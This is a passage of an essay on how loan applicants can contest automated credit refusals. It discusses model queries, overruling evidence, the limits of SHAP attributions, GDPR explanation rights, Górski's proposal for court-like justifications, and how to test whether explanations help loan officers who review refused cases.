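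The argument requires the applicant to accept that the model is correct, but the lender can hardly reject that assumption while it continues to use the model. The applicant needs to see the data the lender entered and find out what the model would do with the right data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs. These tests would also show applicants which errors are not worth disputing. For example, if the lender wrongly recorded a short credit history for somebody with low income and high debt, correcting it would raise the score from 10 to 30, but the lender would still refuse.

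The file may also be accurate but incomplete. For example, the applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, but the form has no field for it. The refusal may then be right given the recorded data but wrong once the lender takes the contract into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. They base the idea on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. The principle requires people to take everything they know into account when forming beliefs.

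They also offer a theorem in support, arguing that extra information never increases the expected number of people a lender misjudges if the lender estimates probabilities perfectly both with and without it. However, their proof works only if the approval threshold is 50 percent. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and 200 applicants have identical data. If 170 of them (85 percent) would repay, the lender approves everyone and misjudges the 30 who default. Extra information then divides the applicants into two groups of 100, in which 95 and 75 people would repay. The lender now refuses the second group, so it misjudges the 75 people in it who would have repaid and the 5 in the first group who default, 80 in total.

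The lender is still better off. An 80 percent threshold makes sense if a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. If each repaid loan earns 1, the lender's profit rises from 170 − 120 = 50 to 95 − 20 = 75. More information therefore improves decisions by the lender's standard, but it can also lead the lender to turn away more people who would have repaid.

This weakens the theorem as an argument for applicants as a group, though not for the individual with a new job. Applicants who contest a refusal choose what to submit, so they will mostly submit evidence in their favour. The lender has to allow for that, usually without data on how much a signed contract improves the chance of repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the applicant must then argue her own case, and that the outcome will often be negotiated. They think the lender should be most willing to listen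 when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about her.

### The cost to lenders

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would be demanding. A lender would have to train several models that all meet its standards for fairness and accountability. Giving people their data and letting them query the model could expose business secrets, and employees would have to read whatever applicants sent in.

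Once the lender has trained 20 models, comparing them for one applicant means computing 20 scores, far fewer than a single Kernel SHAP explanation needs. Validating the models and paying staff to review evidence would probably cost much more than this computing. A lender could limit the expense by showing every refused applicant their data and comparing models only for those who contest the decision.

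Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision is effectively meaningless without such evidence, and that a lender that cannot support that right should perhaps not automate the decision. This is convincing for a large loan, but less so for a phone contract worth ten euros a month, where a company might respond by refusing more people or asking everyone for a deposit.

Loan applicants who expect to default still want to be approved, and if they can query the model, they may discover which false answer would get them the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that applicants and lenders both want correct decisions, and leave open who should supply and judge the evidence when their interests conflict. Requiring proof of every correction would prevent the simplest abuse.

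Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. For example, a bank that buys scores from a bureau cannot train 20 versions of the bureau's model.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all this evidence. The GDPR lets people express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts. Its right to an explanation could cover queries and the disagreement between models. The case for queries is fairly good, since the EU's highest court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. Neither that court nor Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required a company to reveal what other models would have decided. Freiesleben and colleagues base the duty to minimise errors on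 recital 71, which is not binding.

### How attributions can still help

The theorems concern what an explanation proves on its own, but an applicant may only need it to decide which inputs to check. A model like Rotterdam's has hundreds of inputs, and few people would check them all. If SHAP attributes −20 points to high debt and the applicant has no debts, she knows to ask for her debt record. Her evidence is then the error in that record rather than the attribution. An attribution can also lead her to overlook an error. If the lender wrongly recorded a low income for her and the reference person also has a low income, SHAP gives income a value of 0. She should therefore receive the complete list of her recorded inputs along with the attributions.

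Attributions are more useful when an applicant complains that the lender used an unlawful factor. Exact SHAP values with independent filling are always zero for a feature that the model ignores. A nonzero value for sex therefore proves that the model uses the entry for sex, and the applicant needs no intuition about what a sensible model would do. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints about discrimination, so their results do not count against this use.

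A feature's attribution value is limited evidence for contesting a decision. An approximate calculation can produce a small nonzero value by chance. A zero does not clear the lender, because other features can stand in for the one the lender removed, as happened in Amsterdam. The factor may also have made no difference to the outcome, for instance if it lowered the applicant's score by 2 points when she was 20 points short. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 papers and found seven recurring claims about how explanations promote fairness, to which they attach important caveats.

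An odd explanation can also start an investigation that the applicant could not carry out alone. In the German Credit example, monotonicity means that if the lender was right to approve a request for 1,382, it was wrong to refuse one for 1,344. The lender can reply that it should have refused the larger request too, but then it has to admit that its model approves people it should not.

A regulator who followed this up would find a questionable model. The tree classified about 68 percent of the test applicants correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70 percent. It refused 26 percent of the applicants with good credit, compared with 7 percent for the smaller tree. However, the published figures imply that the larger tree approved only 27 of the 60 test applicants with bad credit, while the smaller tree approved 44. A lender mainly concerned about defaults might therefore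 still prefer the larger tree, but it would have to explain that choice.

Applicants would be less likely to mistake a lead for proof if the lender explained the difference. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes accompanying an explanation with a card that states its limitations, and suggests that affected people could receive the card as well as professionals. For a SHAP explanation, the card could state that the values divide up a score but do not show whether the score is accurate.

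### Justifying the decision

Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions to consumers, as courts justify theirs, instead of passing on technical explanations. Philosophers of science distinguish between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). Attributions belong to the context of discovery. Górski argues that they mainly help developers look for faults, and that a lender who passes them on to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies with the law but the consumer learns nothing they can use.

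In support, Górski cites earlier studies in which lawyers saw explanations from tools such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of passages in which the software had marked the fragments that mattered most to its classification. Tax lawyers likewise found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. These studies concern lawyers, but loan applicants are unlikely to find the output easier to understand.

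Górski draws on guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities to describe what a justification should contain. The guidelines say that a company should explain which categories of data it used and why they are relevant, how it built the person's profile, and how it used the profile in the decision.

The lender that refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 percent of income might justify a refusal like this: "Your repayments take up 50 percent of your income. We do not lend above 40 percent, because too many borrowers above that level fall behind." The applicant can dispute each part of this by showing that she has paid off one of the loans, questioning whether the limit suits someone with her low rent, or sending in her new employment contract. A justification therefore helps applicants offer corrections to the data and overlooked facts, two of the kinds of evidence that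 Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, but it would not reveal that other models disagree.

Górski suggests that large language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such a system would make it easy to justify any decision, whether or not the reasons were real.

The lender can check a justification against its model by changing the facts it cites. If the lender gives repayments as the only reason for refusal, the model should approve the same applicant with repayments at 30 percent of income. If the model still refuses, the justification is incomplete. Consumers may not need technical explanations, but somebody has to use technical methods to check whether the justification is true.

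Górski's argument also implies that Sovrano and colleagues' ranking of explanation methods is incomplete, because none of the properties they rated shows whether an applicant who reads the explanation can find a mistake in the decision.

A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that research meant to connect explanation methods with the law mostly fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). For example, Freiesleben and colleagues note that the 2017 paper that proposed counterfactual explanations did not specify when a challenge based on one should succeed. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues reviewed the literature and called contestability an "empty promise" that lacked a formal definition and an algorithm to guarantee it. They proposed a definition, but it also covers risk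 analysis and accountability, so an explanation system could improve by their standard without helping anyone get a refusal reversed.

*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that rights to an explanation are a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. The mismatch is real when a justification claims to describe how 500 trees reached a score. It is less of an obstacle when correcting a wrong debt entry, because the applicant and the lender only have to agree on the facts and rerun the model.

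### Do explanations improve the review?

If the applicant asks for human intervention, a loan officer will review her case, possibly with a list of attributions on the screen. Freiesleben and colleagues prove what an explanation can logically establish, and Górski makes a legal argument. Neither measures whether loan officers correct more wrong refusals when they see attributions.

Research from University College Dublin suggests that explanations may reduce the number of people who ask for a review. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explaining how the AI reached its decisions made people trust unfavourable court rulings more and less inclined to appeal. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the rulings were correct. The finding covers what people intended to do, not how accurately a judge or loan officer would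 have decided an appeal.

A test of reviewers would need cases with known outcomes. Researchers could divide loan officers at random into two groups, give both the same refusals to review, and show attributions to only one. They would have to count corrected mistakes and new mistakes separately, as this invented result for 100 refusals shows:

| | Without attributions | With attributions |
|---|---|---|
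| Wrong refusals that officers reverse (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct refusals that officers reverse (of 80) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 80 | 84 |

Overall accuracy rises by 4 percentage points because the officers overturn fewer correct refusals, but they also overturn fewer wrong ones. Reporting only overall accuracy would make the attributions look like a success, even though they made contesting a wrong refusal less likely to work.

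Lenders rarely have the data for such a test, because they don't find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid. A lender could get this data by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and recording who repays. It would lose money on some of those loans, but it could measure whether attributions help its loan officers and learn how many of the applicants it refuses would have repaid.
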